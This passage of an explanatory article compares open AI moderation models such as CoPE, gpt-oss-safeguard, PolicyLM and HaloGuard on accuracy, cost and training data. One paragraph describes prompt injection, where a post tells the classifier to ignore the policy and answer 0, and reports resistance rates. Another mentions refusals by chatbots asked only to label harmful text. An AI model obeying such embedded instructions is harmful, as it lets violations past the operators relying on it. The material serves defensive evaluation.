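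| Test | CoPE-A-9B | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (internal) | 91 | 87 | 73 | 74 | 80 |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 84 | 84 | 74 | 83 | 82 |
| Toxicity | 90 | 75 | 49 | – | – |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 | 73 | 78 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 | – | 52 |

The dashes mark areas that a fixed-category model doesn't cover. Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model of about the same size as CoPE, caught most violations but also flagged a lot of harmless content, with precision between 33% and 62%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's much larger commercial model, tended to miss violations instead. On the internal hate-speech test, it had a precision of 97% and a recall of 78%, while CoPE had 89% and 93%. On harassment, every post GPT-4o flagged was a violation, but it found only 17% of all violations.

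CoPE's advantage almost disappears on Ethos, where it ties with GPT-4o and leads Llama Guard 3 by one point, compared with 17 points on the internal hate-speech set. One explanation is that Ethos uses a fairly conventional definition of hate speech, so a model with fixed categories does nearly as well as one that can read a policy. Another is that the internal tests favour CoPE because they were made with the same policy format, labelling tool and reviewers as its training data. Both could be true, and a single external test cannot show how much each contributes.

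The toxicity result gives some support to the first explanation. The team's policy defines toxicity narrowly, as incivility towards other people in the conversation. GPT-4o found 89% of the violations, but only 64% of its flags were correct, possibly because it applied a broader, everyday idea of toxicity. CoPE's flags were correct 93% of the time. However, the paper doesn't test a copy of CoPE trained on the same amount of data without the contradictions. The training process as a whole worked on these tests, but the scores don't show how much of the gain came from the contradictory labels.

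Chakrabarti and colleagues do not know whether the low score on harassment comes from inconsistent data or from the difficulty of the subject. Missing context may be part of the problem. A message can be harassment because its sender has already written to the same person ten times, but CoPE classifies only the text it is given.

The need for clear policies also limits what the method can handle. Applying a rule against misinformation, for example, requires knowing whether a claim is true, so CoPE cannot do it unless the operator supplies the relevant facts. Chakrabarti and colleagues accept that highly subjective categories may never reach the required agreement, but they see a benefit in making policy writers state their criteria. Large platforms already write detailed rules so that thousands of human reviewers reach the same decision. A precise rule can still capture the intended one poorly,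 and high agreement would not reveal that.

The team trained and tested the model only in English. ROOST warns in the documentation for its moderation software, Coop, that performance "degrades significantly" outside US English. Coop also cuts off text after 8,000 tokens, so the classifier misses any violation that comes later. The team had not systematically audited how the model treats different demographic groups. Contradictory policies might make the model less likely to rely on cultural stereotypes, but the team presents this as something to test.

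### CoPE-B-A4B and a new set of labels

Zentropi released a second generation of CoPE in May 2026. *CoPE-B-A4B* describes the new model, which is based on Google's Gemma 4 and has 25.2 billion parameters. It uses only 3.8 billion of them for each token, because each layer contains 128 small networks, called experts, and selects eight at a time. The model is therefore about as fast as an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model, but it still needs about 52 gigabytes of memory to hold all its weights. It accepts up to 256,000 tokens of policy and content, 32 times as many as CoPE-A. ROOST found that it answered in less than a second on ordinary graphics cards, even with long policies.

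Zentropi still trained the model on contradictory policies, but used language models to relabel the data in four passes. It also relabelled the test data, again keeping test policies and posts separate from those used in training. The table shows F1 in per cent, with CoPE-A's original scores for comparison.

| Harm area | CoPE-A, original test | CoPE-A, new test | CoPE-B-A4B | Gemma 4 before fine-tuning | GPT-5.4 |
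|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | – | 68 | 76 | 81 | 76 |
| Harassment | 73 | 71 | 72 | 65 | 74 |
| Hate speech | 91 | 81 | 87 | 86 | 91 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 91 | 93 | 84 | 93 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 95 | 81 | 87 | 88 |
| Toxicity | 90 | 77 | 80 | 65 | 58 |
| Violence | – | 76 | 75 | 63 | 66 |
| Average | – | 80 | 81 | 76 | 78 |

Llama Guard 4 averaged 52, and a version of CoPE-B that also accepts images averaged 82.

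CoPE-A's weights did not change between the two tests, yet its score fell by 10 points on hate speech and 13 on toxicity, and rose by 6 on sexual content. These changes are far larger than the one-point difference between CoPE-A's and CoPE-B's averages. Some of the tests also seem to be very small. Zentropi does not give their sizes, but every model's recall on violence matches a whole number of posts out of 39. If that test had only 39 violations, one extra mistake would lower recall by more than two and a half points, and the difference between 75 and 76 would not be meaningful.

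CoPE-B's lead over GPT-5.4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, depends on the toxicity category. Without it, GPT-5.4 would average 81.3 and CoPE-B 80.7. GPT-5.4 caught every violation of the toxicity policy, but only 41% of its flags were correct. The toxicity result still counts in CoPE-B's favor, because the policy is unusual and CoPE-B is meant to follow such policies. But an operator with more conventional rules might see little difference in accuracy and have to choose mainly on cost, speed and privacy.

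Fine-tuning raised Gemma 4's F1 by 15 points on toxicity and 12 on violence, barely changed it on hate speech, and lowered it by 5 on drugs and 6 on sexual content. On sexual content, CoPE-B also did much worse than its predecessor, with precision dropping from 98% to 69%.

Zentropi's answer to this drop is to rewrite the policy to fit the operator's own labelled examples. It also advises operators to revise policies tuned for CoPE-A and reset their thresholds, because CoPE-B tends to be more confident. An operator can change the rules without retraining the model, but still has to test each new version of the policy, because the exact wording matters even for a model trained to interpret policies.

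Zentropi automated some of this work in September 2026 with a tool based on the same idea as Binocular Labeling. *Optimizing our Policy Optimizers* (Zentropi, 2026) explains that a label is correct only in relation to a particular policy text, so when CoPE disagrees with a human label, the error may be in either the policy or the label. The tool can write many versions of a policy, run CoPE with each and keep the versions whose results best match the labels. It can also keep the policy fixed and propose corrections to the labels, or alternate between the two until CoPE's score against the labels stops rising.

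On policies that Zentropi already considered mature, changing only the policy raised F1 by 8.4% on average. Alternating between changing the policy and correcting the labels raised it by 11.2%, but Zentropi measured that gain against the corrected labels, so part of it may come from changing the answers to fit the policy. This is an improvement where the original labels were wrong, but the tool could also erase a distinction that the labels recorded and the policy's author had failed to put into words, so a person should still review the changes.

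A model that can apply any policy can also apply a repressive one. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research that found laws in at least 21 countries requiring or encouraging platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured political, social or religious speech. They argue that small communities also benefit, because they can enforce their own rules without inheriting a large platform's. To limit misuse, they recommend a licence that bans mass surveillance, but acknowledge that it would be hard to enforce. CoPE-A's documentation prohibits surveillance. CoPE-B has the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and its documentation only discourages surveillance.

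### Many policies in one pass

CoPE-A and CoPE-B-A4B give one yes-or-no answer per request, so a platform that wants separate verdicts on hate speech, threats and self-harm has to run the model three times. If it put all three policies into one request, the single answer would not show which policy the post had broken.

Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) introduces a model that returns several verdicts at once. CoPE-B-S1 was released in October 2026 and also has open weights. According to Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026), it accepts up to 26 policy questions with one piece of content and returns a probability for each, such as 0.97. The software reads every probability directly from the model's calculations as the model processes the input, so the model writes no text.

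When an ordinary language model answers several questions in one request, one verdict can influence the next. After labeling a post hateful, for example, it may be more likely to label the same post a threat. Zentropi trained CoPE-B-S1 to keep the verdicts independent, and also trained it on more safety subjects. The company reports a higher score on its own test of how well a model follows changes in policy.

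The other saving comes from the order of the input. A message may be 50 tokens long, while a detailed policy can run to 1,000 or more and stays the same from one message to the next. Checking one message separately against 20 policies of 1,000 tokens each means processing 21,000 tokens. CoPE-B-S1's software processes the policies once and reuses the saved result, so each later message adds little more than its own 50 tokens, though consulting the saved result still takes some time.

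The hosted version costs $0.01 per million tokens after a free introductory allowance, compared with $2.50 for GPT-5.4. At those prices, a billion checks of 1,000 tokens each would cost $10,000 with CoPE-B-S1 and $2.5 million with GPT-5.4. Ponak and colleagues report that Musubi's PolicyLM, a much smaller open model with 1.7 billion parameters, also reads an operator's policy and scores several categories in one pass.

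Zentropi still recommends asking a question again separately if the model's confidence is low and the decision is sensitive, such as closing a user's account. This suggests that the verdicts are not yet fully independent, and that running many policies together makes the model somewhat less accurate in difficult cases.

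## How gpt-oss-safeguard reasons from a written policy

Like CoPE, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as text with each request, but it writes out its reasoning before its verdict, while CoPE gives no explanation. An operator can read the reasoning to see which rule the model applied, and can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. OpenAI released the model in October 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, in versions with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Both handle only text.

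### What OpenAI discloses about the training

Both models are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight general-purpose models. OpenAI describes the two as an open implementation of the method behind Safety Reasoner, an internal tool. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning. It gave the model policies and content to label, rewarded it when its verdict matched the judgment of human experts, and updated it to make rewarded attempts more likely. The experts only have to supply verdicts, not reasoning for the model to copy.

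OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) says that the company trained the models without extra biology or cybersecurity data. OpenAI has not published the training examples or disclosed how many there were or how many policies they covered. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the models were trained on the same content under contradictory policies, as CoPE was.

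The fine-tuning may also have solved a more basic problem, which is that a chatbot's safety training can make it refuse to handle harmful text even when it is only asked to label it. In *GMP* (2026), a moderation benchmark, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss gave no usable answer on more than 90% of items. Most often, the gpt-oss models returned nothing.

### Writing the policy prompt

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which the company prepared with ROOST, recommends four parts: an instruction, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and examples close to the boundary. A film forum's rule against spoilers could look like this:

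| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Decide whether the post breaks the spoiler rule. Return exactly one character: 1 if it does, 0 if it does not. |
| Definitions | A spoiler is a statement that reveals how a film ends or who committed its central crime. |
| Violates (1) | The post contains a spoiler and does not begin with the word "SPOILER". |
| Safe (0) | The post gives an opinion of the ending without revealing it, or begins with the word "SPOILER". |
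| Examples | "The captain was the thief all along!" (1) "SPOILER: the captain did it." (0) "I hated the last ten minutes." (0) "Don't get attached to the captain, he's the thief." (1) |

Given the post "Loved it, though I guessed early that the gardener did it", the model might reason that the post identifies a culprit, which fits the definition, and has no warning. It would then output 1. If the forum later decides to allow spoilers for older films, it can edit the policy, but it must also give the model each film's release date.

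The guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually" because they don't specify when an exception applies. It also recommends sending ambiguous cases to human review and stating which rule takes precedence when rules conflict. An operator can ask the model for more than a 0 or 1, such as the identifier of the broken rule and a one-sentence rationale.

OpenAI's early testing suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, though the model can still give reasonable results with about 10,000. Real policies are often far longer. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3,000 words in Bluesky's moderation policy and 26,000 in Meta's. An operator with rules that long would have to shorten them or split them by subject.

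Shortening a policy may remove the details that prevent false alarms. Majumdar and colleagues gave general-purpose models different parts of Bluesky's policy and tested them on 1,000 random posts, some with images. Compared with a list of labels alone, adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. However, when asked for supporting rules on another set of posts, one model never cited half of the policy's 177 rules. This suggests that an operator can safely shorten a policy if it first finds out which rules affect the verdicts on its own content.

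Small developers may have no policy to start from. In March 2026, OpenAI released six policies for services used by teenagers, formatted as prompts. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) credits the non-profit Common Sense Media and the organisation everyone.ai with helping to define their scope and edge cases. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and expects developers to adapt them. The policies are ordinary text, so they also work with other reasoning models.

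### Why 46% is better than it sounds

OpenAI's main test gives the model several policies at once. The model labels each text under every policy, and its answer counts as correct only if all the labels are right. OpenAI calls the share of correct answers multi-policy accuracy. The table below shows it in per cent, along with F1 on two public test sets.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
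|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The measure is severe because errors accumulate. If a model has accuracy $a$ on each of $k$ policies, and its mistakes on them are independent, then

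$$\text{multi-policy accuracy} = a^k$$

If a model is 90% accurate on each of five policies and its errors are independent, it judges $0.9^5$, or 59%, of texts correctly under all five. This share could range from 50%, if no two errors fell on the same text, to 90%, if the errors for every policy fell on the same texts.

OpenAI doesn't report how many policies it used. If it used five and the mistakes were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy per policy and the smaller base model's 32.1% to about 80%, shrinking the gap from 14 points to six. Supplying several policies together may also make each verdict less accurate. OpenAI's user guide reports a small but meaningful loss of accuracy as policies are added, which Zentropi tried to reduce when training CoPE-B-S1.

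The measure gives no credit for getting four labels out of five right and doesn't distinguish missed violations from false alarms. An operator who needs high recall on threats but can tolerate errors on spam would learn more from separate scores for each policy.

The comparison with the base models is the most informative because it shows the effect of the fine-tuning, which was a gain of 11 to 14 points. The smaller model beats gpt-5-thinking, a much larger OpenAI model, by only 0.4 points, so it is safer to treat them as equal. The test also uses OpenAI's own policies and labels, and the company hasn't said how closely they resemble the training data.

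On the public sets, the gains over the base models are smaller, at about 2.5 to 4 points. Model size makes almost no difference, and the 20-billion-parameter version does slightly better than the larger one on ToxicChat. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter model does about as well on these sets in loose mode, so reading a policy has no clear advantage for familiar kinds of harm.

The prompts may account for part of this. For OpenAI Moderation, the company used its internal safety policies and adapted one of them to allow for later changes. For ToxicChat, it wrote a short prompt based on those policies, although ToxicChat's human labellers had followed different rules.

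### How much reasoning helps

A reasoning model writes its chain of thought one token at a time, so a longer chain takes more time. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard at all three effort settings on four A100 graphics cards, using five public safety datasets and one set of their own policies.

| Reasoning effort | Tokens written | Seconds per check | Average F1 |
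|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 199 | 8.1 | 90.5 |
| Medium | 570 | 22.1 | 90.0 |
| High | 1,600 | 63.0 | 82.0 |

The model generated about 25 tokens per second at every effort setting, so the difference in time comes from the length of its reasoning. Medium effort, the default, took nearly three times as long as low effort and was no more accurate. High effort scored worse than low on all six sets. This may be because a cap on output length, which OpenAI advises against, cut off long answers before the verdict. Whatever the cause, operators should test low effort first.

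Even at low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-safeguard is slow compared with a classifier that writes only a label. On text and images, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* measured a latency of about 10 seconds for a reasoning guard and 68 milliseconds for a label-only guard, which also had the higher F1 on responses.

Some models let the user turn reasoning off, which isolates its effect in a way that comparing different models doesn't. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports results for one such model under several custom policies. Reasoning raised its F1 from 72 to 83 in a game scenario and from 86 to 89 on tax rules, but lowered it from 86 to 73 in a film scenario and from 91 to 86 on a general safety policy.

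Kazemi Rad and colleagues also trained their own model, AdaGuard, to work with or without reasoning. Reasoning raised its F1 from 86.6 to 88.2 on policies from categories absent from its training. The average gain over all six sets was only 0.4 points, while the time per check rose from 2.6 to 11.6 seconds. These results fit Na's finding that reasoning adds little on standard benchmarks. Reasoning may help more with unfamiliar policies, but the film scenario shows that an operator can't rely on this.

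### Limits of the model and its explanations

OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, especially for complex risks. gpt-oss-safeguard is more useful where such examples don't exist, such as when a new scam appears or a forum has a unique rule. OpenAI also warns that it needs too much time and computing power to check everything on a large platform. In some of OpenAI's own product launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power.

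The explanations can also be wrong. OpenAI did not train the chain of reasoning directly, because it wants the text to remain useful for monitoring how the model reaches its verdicts. As a result, the chain can include invented material, such as rules missing from the operator's policy. Moderators should check even a fluent explanation against the policy before using it to answer a user's appeal.

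Comparing the rules that two models cite for their verdicts can show a policy writer where a rule is open to two readings, though it does not prove that the cited rules caused the verdicts. Majumdar and colleagues found that two models tended to cite the same rules when their verdicts agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between how often each model cited each rule. When the verdicts differed, the correlation dropped to 0.58. For example, one model might cite the definition of rudeness while the other cited an exception to it.

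Another risk is that a post could include an instruction to ignore the policy and answer 0. The policy goes in the system message, which the model should obey over the user message containing the post. OpenAI tested a similar conflict in a chat setting, where a user message tried to make the model write a phrase that the system message forbade. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for their base models. OpenAI doesn't know why the fine-tuned models did worse. The result may not carry over to moderation, but it gives operators a reason to include posts containing instructions in their tests.

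### Routing: a fast model first

Operators can limit the cost of reasoning by using it selectively. A fast model screens every message, and only the doubtful ones go to the reasoning model. Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *SafeRoute*, observe that a small guard model handles many inputs reliably and that only a small fraction need a large one. If $c_{\text{fast}}$ and $c_{\text{slow}}$ are the costs of one check by each model, and $r$ is the share of messages that go on to the slow model, the average cost per message is

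$$C = c_{\text{fast}} + r \times c_{\text{slow}}$$

Suppose a platform checks a billion messages of 50 tokens each against a 500-token policy. The fast model reads 550 tokens per message. The reasoning model reads the same 550 and generates another 570, the average at medium effort. CoPE-B-S1, used here as the fast model, costs $0.01 per million tokens. Zentropi lists a hosted price of $0.03 per million tokens for gpt-oss-120b, the base of the larger gpt-oss-safeguard. At those prices, checking the billion messages would cost $5,500 with the fast model and $33,600 with the reasoning model.

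The table assumes that 0.5% of messages are harmful, that the reasoning model has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and that the two models' mistakes are independent. At a high threshold, the fast model has the same error rates as the reasoning model. Lowering the threshold raises the fast model's recall to 98% and its false positive rate to 5%.

| Design | Share sent to the reasoning model | Recall | Precision | Cost |
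|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model alone | 100% | 90% | 31% | $33,600 |
| Fast model, high threshold, then reasoning | 1.4% | 81% | 98% | $5,990 |
| Fast model, low threshold, then reasoning | 5.5% | 88% | 90% | $7,340 |

Lowering the first threshold costs about $1,350 more but recovers most of the lost recall. OpenAI tunes its own first-stage classifiers to miss very little because the reasoning model can correct a false alarm but never receives a violation that the first model misses. Hosts usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, so the actual saving from routing is probably larger.

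A platform could run the reasoning model less often by blocking messages with very high scores immediately and sending it only those in the middle range. But guard models tend to be overconfident, so some of their mistakes would have extreme scores and never get a second check.

Routing lowers the average delay, but a message sent to the reasoning model still takes many seconds to classify. In some products, OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner alongside the service so the user doesn't have to wait, and intervenes if the model finds a problem.

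### PolicyLM and the choice of a first model

In October 2026, ROOST and the moderation company Musubi published *Choosing and Routing Open Safety Models*, a guide to these decisions. According to Ponak and colleagues, it starts with four questions: how accurate a model is on the operator's policy, what it costs at the operator's scale, how fast it is, and how easily the operator can steer it when the policy changes. The second part covers thresholds, when to pass a message from a small model to a larger one, and when a single model is better.

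The guide came out alongside Musubi's PolicyLM-1.7B, which is fast enough to check live chat against an operator's own policy. Live chat had mostly relied on fixed-category classifiers because models that write out an answer take seconds. Like CoPE-B-S1, PolicyLM is a decision model, which scores predefined answers and writes no text.

Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B* explains how an earlier, smaller version applies a written policy. The software puts the policy categories and the message into one input, with a marker before each category. The model then converts its internal state at each marker into a probability.

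That smaller version bases its verdict mostly on the message itself and less on each clause of the policy, so changing one rule doesn't reliably change the verdict. In a routed system, if the operator adds an exemption, the smaller model may keep flagging exempt messages, but the reasoning model can apply the new clause and clear them. If the operator adds a prohibition, the smaller model may pass the newly forbidden messages, which then never reach the reasoning model. The operator therefore has to retest the smaller model after every policy change that forbids something new.

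The 1-billion-parameter PolicyLM produces low scores on custom policies, so its default threshold is 0.115, and a setting that reduces false alarms uses 0.435. A threshold of 0.5 would miss many violations. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) reports people using 0.5 with other decision models without checking whether it suits the task.

Decision models are also available as hosted services, such as TypeSafe's Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares Jev with the guardrails from Red Hat, an enterprise software company, on performance, cost and latency. An operator choosing a first-stage model also needs to measure all three on its own messages and policy.

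AdaGuard moves the routing decision inside one model, which predicts whether each policy is hard to apply to the message and reasons only if it is. During training, Kazemi Rad and colleagues had the model judge the same case with and without reasoning. They gave it the largest reward, 1.5, when reasoning corrected a wrong verdict, and the largest penalty, 1.25, when it made a correct verdict wrong. The resulting model averaged an F1 of 90.3 in 7.5 seconds, compared with 89.7 in 11.6 seconds when it always reasoned. Even 7.5 seconds is far too slow for live chat.

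A small service may not need routing. A forum with 2,000 posts a day could run gpt-oss-safeguard on every post at low effort in about four and a half hours, even if it processed them one at a time. At the hosted price above, the tokens would cost less than ten cents a day.

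## How HaloGuard and Opir are trained on data generated from a list of harms

gpt-oss-safeguard reasons through the policy for every message. A developer can instead use the written policy once, before training. A language model writes harmful examples for every part of the policy, along with harmless examples that resemble them, and a much smaller classifier learns from the result. That classifier can be fast because it doesn't need detailed rules with each message. But if the rules change, the developer has to generate new examples and train it again.

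The method comes from Anthropic, which used it to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the written policy a constitution. It lists forbidden content, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for both. Another model removed accidental refusals, and Anthropic then added translations, paraphrases and jailbreak versions.

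Anthropic has not released the weights, but it tested the classifiers on real traffic. An early version refused about 44% of conversations on Claude.ai. Anthropic then expanded the list of permitted content, enlarged the training set and reset the thresholds. The next version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and increased compute use by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a later system that first screens all traffic with a classifier that uses little compute.

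### From 46 policies to 1.26 million prompts

HaloGuard 1.0, an open-weight classifier that the company Astroware released in July 2026, covers a much wider range of harms. It checks only users' prompts and comes in sizes of 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. *HaloGuard 1.0* (Sangameswaran, S and Lenin, 2026) describes a constitution of 46 policies, of which 29 cover harms such as violence and fraud and 17 cover ordinary subjects such as education and programming. The policies divide into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories.

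The subcategories give the model narrower instructions, because a model asked only for prompts about violence tends to produce a few typical ones. The subcategory on flammable substances for arson lists words that also occur in innocent text, such as "accelerant" and "pour pattern". It also names the harmless subjects that a classifier is most likely to confuse with arson, including fire investigation. The form also varies, with 27 combinations of framing (direct, hypothetical or role-play), depth (overview, steps or technical detail) and format (prose, a list or questions and answers).

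The finished set has 1,259,451 prompts of three kinds, shown here with invented illustrations.

| Kind | Illustration | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | "Which accelerant would burn down my neighbour's shed fastest?" | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless but close to a harm | "How do investigators tell from a pour pattern that someone used an accelerant?" | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Ordinary | "Why does my cake burn at the edges?" | 216,137 | 17.2% |

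Hard negatives are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Like Qwen's paired questions about bombs and cakes, they teach the classifier not to treat shared wording, in this case "accelerant", as a sign of danger. The ordinary prompts teach it not to flag everyday text because of incidental features such as an aggressive tone or odd formatting.

To write a pair, the software retrieves a real prompt from a public dataset as an example of length, tone and vocabulary. A language model then writes, in a single call, a harmful prompt and a harmless twin on the same subject that uses many of the same words. The twin has one of nine kinds of legitimate purpose, such as law, history or journalism. The twin's instructions name four to six real laws, cases or organisations, and a check against search results corrected errors in roughly 3% of these references.

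Some prompts are also disguised, for example with role-play or an encoding. Harmful and harmless prompts get the same disguises, so the disguise alone does not predict the label.

Language models then translate the pairs into 46 languages. In an early version, they translated only the harmful prompts, and the classifier flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Translating the harmless prompts too reduced that problem. However, more of the harmful translations were discarded because the model had refused or translated badly, so harmless translations made up about two-thirds of the data, which lowered recall on English tests. Astroware now limits how many examples each language can contribute to a subcategory. English makes up about 37% of the training set.

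### Catching the generating model's mistakes

The classifier can learn any mistake the generating model makes. When asked to translate a prompt into Swahili, one model replied with a refusal. The filter looked for English phrases, so it missed the refusal and stored it as a harmless prompt. Astroware now converts each translation into a vector that represents its meaning and compares it with 16 standard refusals. Refusals in other languages had similarity scores of 0.85 to 0.95, while ordinary content scored 0.40 to 0.61, so a threshold of 0.72 separates them well.

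Other checks look for harmless twins that contain usable instructions for causing harm. A judge model compares each prompt with the constitution and rewrites it if it no longer matches. The generating models tend to write longer prompts than requested, so the software sets the requested length below the length needed. Another filter removes translations that repeat the same words, as more than 27% of one model's Yoruba output did.

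In a trial with Amharic, one of the checking models rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations that manual review found to be accurate. Astroware turned that check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so mistranslations in those languages are more likely to reach the training set.

Synthetic data also makes it easy to contaminate a test by accident. If a harmful arson prompt is in the training set and its harmless twin is in the test set, the classifier has already been trained on the subject and much of the wording. A search for identical strings would not find the overlap. HaloGuard's software therefore assigns a prompt, its twin, its disguised versions and all its translations as one group to either training or testing.

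### How well HaloGuard 1.0 works

HaloGuard 1.0 writes "safe" or "unsafe" and then one of 29 harm categories. According to Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, the smaller model counts a prompt as unsafe if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.65, whatever the category.

Astroware tested both sizes on seven public sets of English prompts. The table shows F1 in per cent, and its last column shows whether the training split of the same dataset supplied examples or style models for HaloGuard.

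| Test set | HaloGuard 0.8B | HaloGuard 4B | Best rival | Same source in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 83.7 | 87.4 | 81.0 | Not listed |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | Not listed |
| HarmBench | 98.7 | 99.2 | 100.0 | Not listed |
| Aegis | 86.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 | Yes |
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.9 | 89.2 | 86.8 | Yes |
| ToxicChat | 83.5 | 84.5 | 75.6 | Yes |
| WildGuardTest | 95.9 | 96.2 | 88.9 | Yes |
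| Average | 90.9 | 92.1 | 87.0 | |

These are strong results for such small models, but the largest leads are on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, and Astroware used the training portions of both. That is legitimate, and some rivals did the same, but it makes them weaker tests of how HaloGuard handles unfamiliar prompts. The comparison also uses Qwen3Guard's strict mode. In loose mode, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 82.8 on ToxicChat, which would cut the smaller HaloGuard's lead from eight points to less than one.

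The smaller model had a recall of 90.5% and a false positive rate of 4.3%. At those rates, if 0.5% of real prompts were harmful, only about one in ten flagged prompts would be harmful. Sangameswaran and colleagues give the larger model's false positive rate as 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another.

False alarms are much more common in the results by language group. The smaller model wrongly flagged 22% of harmless prompts in English, 68.5% in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. The developers blame a shortage of harmful training examples in the last two groups, but their figures don't support this. Harmful prompts make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 26.7% for a group of mainly European languages that had the lowest rate of false alarms, 16.2%. For the Indic languages, they propose more and cleaner harmless examples, which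 seems to fit the problem better.

Astroware also describes its multilingual benchmark, PolyGuardPrompts, as independent of HaloGuard's training data, but both draw on WildGuard's dataset. PolyGuardPrompts consists largely of translations from that dataset, and HaloGuard's sources include 49,550 WildGuard records. The test prompts may still be new to the model, but their style and subjects are more familiar than Astroware's description suggests.

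The developers also reviewed 1,420 cases in which their model disagreed with a benchmark. They judged 51.5% of these to be labelling errors, such as a harmful label on "Tell me a joke about men". Correcting the errors raised the smaller model's F1 from 90.9 to 95.3. They call this a conservative estimate, but they judged the labels against HaloGuard's own constitution. They also reviewed only the model's apparent failures, so corrections could only raise its score. Some of its apparent successes may also be due to wrong labels.

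HaloGuard 1.0 is also unsuitable for moderating what people say to each other. It detects requests for harmful help, so by design it gives a score near zero to an insult that contains no request.

### When the classifier judges the question instead of the answer

HaloGuard 2.0, released in November 2026, checks chatbot responses after every token, as Qwen3Guard-Stream does. Its first training set had 478,532 responses, which models wrote for prompts from the same constitution. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports that 97.8% of the harmful responses were harmful from the first token, because models with reduced safety training tend to start answering at once. The classifier could therefore do well by judging the prompt and largely ignoring the response.

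A test for this used 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The classifier flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%.

Astroware generated another 106,043 responses to correct the problem. It paired every safe response with a harmful one to the same prompt, and about half of the harmful ones began with a safe passage. The generating model wrote the safe passage and the harmful continuation separately, so the developers knew exactly where the harm began, whereas Qwen had to estimate that point.

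In an earlier attempt, different models wrote the safe and harmful examples in each pair, so the classifier could learn to recognise each model's style. Its accuracy on similar pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its F1 on six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. A test set from the same pipeline as the training data would therefore have made the classifier look much better than it was. The developers attribute part of the difference between these gains to style, and they now have one model write both examples.

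Training only on the new responses made the benchmark results worse, so Astroware averaged the weights of the original model and a copy trained on the corrections. The average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6, level with the best Qwen3Guard models that read the full response. The false positive rate fell from 23.0% to 14.3%, which is still high. Averaging also undid some of the correction. In an earlier round, the corrected model caught 72.6% of harm that began partway through a response, while the averaged model caught 47.6%.

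Astroware searched the training data for copies and near-copies of all 12,347 benchmark responses, but the benchmarks are still not fully independent. The developers had used the first model's errors on them as starting points for new training examples, and they also chose the two decision thresholds on the benchmarks. Choosing the thresholds on one half of the benchmarks and testing on the other lowered the F1 only slightly, to 83.3, but the training examples still reflected errors from both halves.

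HaloGuard 2.0 takes about 22 milliseconds per token to check one response on an Nvidia H100 graphics card. It can check 64 responses at once in almost the same time, an average of about 0.37 milliseconds per token. Astroware gives no speed figures for HaloGuard 1.0.

### How Opir scores categories it was not trained on

Opir, a family of open encoder models from May 2026, also starts from a list of harms, but it lets the operator supply new categories. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) describes a taxonomy of 16 broad categories, 126 narrower ones and 854 specific labels. One of the broad categories covers safe content, including harm prevention and general medical information.

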